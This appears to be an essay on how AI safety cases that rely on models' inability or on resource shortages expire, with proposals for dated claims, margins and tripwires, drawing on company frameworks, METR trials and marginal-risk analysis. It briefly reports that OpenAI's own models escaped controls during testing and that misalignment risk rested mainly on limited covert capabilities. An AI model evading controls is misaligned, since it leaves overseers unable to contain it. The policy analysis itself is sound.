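A probability that was right on the day of release also declines over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each month there is a 3% chance that somebody publishes a tool that defeats one of the components. After a year, the chance that this component still holds is 0.97¹², or about 69%, even if nobody has found a new reason to doubt the original tests.

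AISI adds that confidence should fall as scores approach the danger level. Near that level, a flawed test or a slightly misplaced threshold could reverse the conclusion. Such errors hardly matter when a model fails nearly every task.

### Tools and training added after release

After a model is released, people improve its performance by writing better instructions, connecting it to other software and training it further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers follow public leaderboards and programmers' forums to see what improvements others have found, and set cautious pass marks to allow for those they miss. Developers may miss some improvements because some users have reasons to keep them secret.

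In its framework, OpenAI rightly treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. But an inability argument requires a ceiling, so the developer has to add an allowance to the test result for future improvements, as Buhl and colleagues did with their one-year buffer.

A developer's options when the allowance runs out depend on how it released the model. A company that hosts the model can add safeguards or withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open-weight model offline, so its safety case requires more foresight. If that case had an expiry date, readers would know when to stop believing it, but the developer would still have no way to act. The allowance would have to cover every year in which people might use the model.

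### Margins, intervals and forecasts in current rules

Under OpenAI's framework, removing a shortage can be enough to put a model in a higher danger level. A model reaches "High" for hacking if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". In biology, it reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests every new frontier model before release. It has no fixed interval for retesting, but tests an existing model again if conditions change enough to invalidate the earlier report, for example when it publishes the weights or lets customers train the model further. This is sensible for changes that OpenAI makes itself, but a tool published by somebody else triggers a new test only if OpenAI notices it.

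Scores can change a lot between tests. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's result on a set of capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with another model that November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity risk.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required a sixfold "scaling buffer" and tests every three months. Anthropic later dropped the buffer. In its record of changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It also lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024, to avoid rushed and poorer tests. Both reasons are understandable, but Anthropic then relied on each round of tests for longer,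 with no stated margin to cover that period.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report on all major risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. One of its danger thresholds is based on a shortage, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of "the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic specifies this shortage unusually well. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and there are perhaps hundreds of the specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

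Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines processing power with better training methods) and after every three months of further training. In 2025 the company instead described alert thresholds, which are test scores indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The margin between an alert threshold and the critical level therefore depends on the interval between tests.

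On paper, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires more than the companies' own policies. Signatories must include safety margins that allow for improvements after the assessment, and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary issued under the code in May 2026, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Those conditions are close to tripwires, but the summary gives no dates for its risk tiers, so outsiders cannot check the forecasts.

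### When a company cannot rule out a risk

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed the lower standard only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger level. Anthropic therefore treated the failure of an inability argument as a reason to tighten safeguards.

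OpenAI has adopted the same practice, and events in 2026 show how quickly a company may need it. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra, and it announced this the next day (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet that level, and two days later it released the model with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). If OpenAI had waited for the second conclusion before strengthening its safeguards, it would have had two days to do so before the release.

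The episode also exposed a weakness in the framework, because OpenAI had decided in advance what observation would call for a response, but not what the response would be. The 2025 version required the company to halt development of a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, 11 days after the company's first warning.

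Ruling out risks has become harder in other areas too. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly hard to establish and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. By August its best task-based tests of that ability had reached their limit, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A test that models always pass cannot measure how close they are to the next level.

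### METR's review of a different risk

Arguments about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, also rely on weakness. The first supporting claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not do much harm unnoticed. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

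METR published a review of that section on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This review concerns misalignment, so it is not evidence about whether a person could use the same models to attack a network or make a weapon. It shows that a careful outside reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the support offered for it. The conclusion is then justified only while the remaining support holds, and here that support was that the models were not yet capable enough. METR had been less persuaded by Anthropic's February report, and found in the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated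 R&D" section* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

### Trials that take longer than releases

Careful trials with people give better evidence than puzzles but take longer to produce it. According to METR's account of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. The trial's laboratory work alone took eight weeks. METR therefore proposes running a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, and using the results to help calibrate the quick tests that companies run on every model.

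Even with two trials a year, published results would lag. The novice trial began in June 2025 and its results came out eight months later. If each trial took as long and a new one started every six months, the latest published result would describe tests that had begun between eight and 14 months earlier. Quicker trials would shorten the delay. Once researchers have recruited participants, they can easily add another model, so one trial can cover several companies' products.

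METR accepts this delay only for releases that a company can partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This reasoning does not hold for open-weight models or for harms too severe to accept even briefly. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop and they improve with use. If a company waits for the result, the shortage would have to last through the trial, the analysis and the building of safeguards.

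### Dates, margins and tripwires

The easiest improvement is to date each claim. "Novices cannot complete this work with AI help" should become "Novices could not complete this work in eight weeks with help from the models of mid-2025". The second version remains true, and a reader in 2027 can see that it doesn't cover later models or longer periods.

The date should come with a margin and a trend. If a requirement halves every h months and people will rely on a claim for L months, the margin at the start must be at least 2^(L/h). L must include the wait until the next test, the test itself and the time needed to put safeguards in place. If these take six, two and four months, L is 12 months. The margin must then be about 2.8 if the requirement halves every eight months, and 8 if it halves every four. A company that tests less often needs a larger margin, but Anthropic did not make this adjustment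 when it doubled the interval between its tests.

Many shortages, most importantly of laboratory skill, have no natural unit of measurement. A developer can still report how far the latest model fell short of the danger level, how far the previous one did, and how much time passed between the two models. If those figures are too unreliable to extrapolate, that is a reason to set an early expiry date.

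A tripwire is a specified observation that ends reliance on a claim. People must be able to make the observation before the harm occurs, and the tripwire needs a named person to look for it and an agreed response. For laboratory skill, a company might decide to stop relying on inexperience if a repeat of the novice trial showed a gain of 15 percentage points. For hacking, a suitable tripwire would be an open-weight model passing a test that only closed models had passed before. A tripwire should go off while some margin remains, before the claim has failed.

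Tripwires tied to one method can miss substitution. An analyst who watches only the price of computing will not notice a new method that needs hardly any computing. It helps to add a broader tripwire, such as a confirmed case of someone reaching the harmful result without the scarce resource, by any method.

### Testing with the shortage assumed away

Evaluators can also find out how much a safety case depends on a shortage by supplying the missing resource. OpenAI does this for several resources at once. Its framework calls for testing versions of its models that almost never refuse, giving them the best supporting software available, and training them further if OpenAI plans to publish the weights.

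Researchers could do the same in a laboratory trial by giving every novice a correct plan, which would show how far manual skill alone holds people back. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that this would matter, because about half of the people who requested materials for the DNA task started the lab work with a plan that could not work. If novices with correct plans still failed, a safety case would no longer have to assume that models give bad advice. If most of them succeeded, the developer would know that its argument depended on errors that the next model might not make.

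A test that removes a shortage measures how much worse things would be without it, but not how likely it is to end. An evaluator who removes every obstacle at once will conclude that almost anything is dangerous, so removing them one at a time, and then in combinations that a single tool could plausibly remove, is more informative.

### Barriers that somebody maintains

Some barriers remain because people maintain them. Governments guard fissile material, DNA suppliers screen orders, and companies run software that blocks dangerous requests. These barriers are a better foundation for a safety case than a shortage that happens to exist, because someone is responsible for them and can strengthen them when conditions change. OpenAI has relied partly on such barriers in keeping nuclear risk in a category for further research, citing the classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment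 that a weapon needs.

A maintained barrier can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on some of its traffic for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters were among the safeguards Anthropic introduced because it could no longer rule out the risk. After discovering the gap, the company raised its past estimate of that risk, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone exploited the gap. But a safety case that cited the filters during those months would have been partly false, and only a check on whether they were running would have revealed the error. A developer that replaces an inability argument with safeguards needs dates and tripwires for the safeguards too.

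### Exaggerated risks, costs and delays

One objection is that these rules exaggerate danger by treating uncertainty as evidence. The novice trial gives this objection some support. It began a month after Anthropic decided that it could not rule out the risk from Opus 4, and it found no benefit from AI on its main measure, so the stricter safeguards may have been premature with respect to novices. But Anthropic could not have known this in May, because the result came nine months later, and a company that must decide before the evidence is available will sometimes be too cautious. The result was also compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

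*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 changes, makes the related point that small-scale misuse would probably come to light before a catastrophe, and that a company can then withdraw a model it hosts. This is a fair reason to accept some risk of fraud or ordinary hacking, where harm builds up over many attempts, but a poor reason to accept the risk of an epidemic, which might begin with the first success.

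Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, they did not involve its most capable classes of model. These records do not show whether the strongest models were well protected, few offenders had access to them, or offenders did not need them. They do show the danger of re-testing only the newest model, since people were misusing older and weaker ones.

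The costs vary widely. Writing down a date, a margin and a tripwire costs almost nothing. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology questions. Those questions can be reused, but models soon outperform experts on most such sets, and the scores then no longer help to rule out risk. Safeguards can cost much more. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. OpenAI introduced the monitoring mainly because its own models had escaped controls during testing, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of guarding against misuse.

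Delay does harm when the model would help doctors, scientists or the people who repair software. Safeguards that refuse legitimate questions also do harm, though METR thinks early practice can reduce these refusals. With an expiry date, a company can still release a hosted model on the evidence it has, as long as it says when that evidence lapses and tightens access if nobody has renewed it. Companies may need to do something similar earlier in development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue certain kinds of frontier training, although it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

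### Marginal risk

A developer may also argue that its model makes little difference because offenders can get the same help elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method for assessing open-weight models. The analyst first identifies a threat, the risk that would exist without the model, and the defences already in place. The analyst then estimates the added, or "marginal", risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the method to misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that existing research was too weak to establish the marginal risk.

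The method is useful. It would have stopped people from treating every deepfake as a new power to deceive when a simple edit would have worked just as well. Its results also depend on shortages, because a model adds nothing at a step offenders can already pass but may add a great deal where a shortage stops them.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a large increase in total risk. If each model raises the risk by 10% over what was available before, the risk will have more than doubled after eight releases, although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. A fixed baseline shows the total increase. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline and Anthropic uses the models of 2023, and both should keep those dates even as the measured increase in risk grows.

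Both companies still leave room for marginal arguments. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it promises to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but it now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its reason is that a careful developer who pauses may let less careful ones set the pace. If the industry-wide risk is high and a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must describe its competitors' models and safeguards in a report, which its board and an independent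 trust must approve.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to retain promises it will not follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. That concern is reasonable. A marginal argument can justify one company's decision while the total risk keeps rising, so a regulator responsible for the total should not accept it as a reason to do nothing.

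### Hwang's claim with a date

Hwang's 2020 claim that makers of custom deepfakes would be short of data had no date or threshold. The version below shows how it might have read with both, for deepfakes of an obscure official. The picture counts and halving times are illustrative.

> In July 2020, a stranger needs about 400 pictures of a person to make a convincing face-swap video. A video is convincing if viewers who see it beside a real one pick out the fake less than 60% of the time. A stranger can find about 40 pictures of a typical junior official, a tenth of what is needed. That gap will last about 30 months if the requirement halves every nine months, but only ten months if it halves every three. We will therefore stop relying on this claim by May 2021, or sooner if anyone demonstrates a convincing video made from 80 pictures or fewer. The claim does not cover attackers who know the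 official, misleading edits or sexual images.

Choosing 80 pictures means the number needed must still halve once before the stranger has enough, which gives three months' warning at the faster rate. An analyst in 2020 had good reason to plan for that rate, because Zakharov and colleagues had already produced still images from a single photograph, and the amount of speech needed to clone a voice had fallen even faster between 2016 and 2018.

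The tripwire might have gone off almost immediately, because from about 2020 research systems could swap a face into existing footage using a single photograph. Somebody would have had to test whether the results convinced viewers. If they did, the claim would have lapsed within months of publication, and anyone who quoted it in 2022 would have been quoting a claim Hwang had already withdrawn. Hwang's other constraints would need separate entries. Training time can have a margin, but the wish to avoid exposure is a motive, so its tripwire would have to be a change in behaviour, such as a government no longer trying to hide its fakes.
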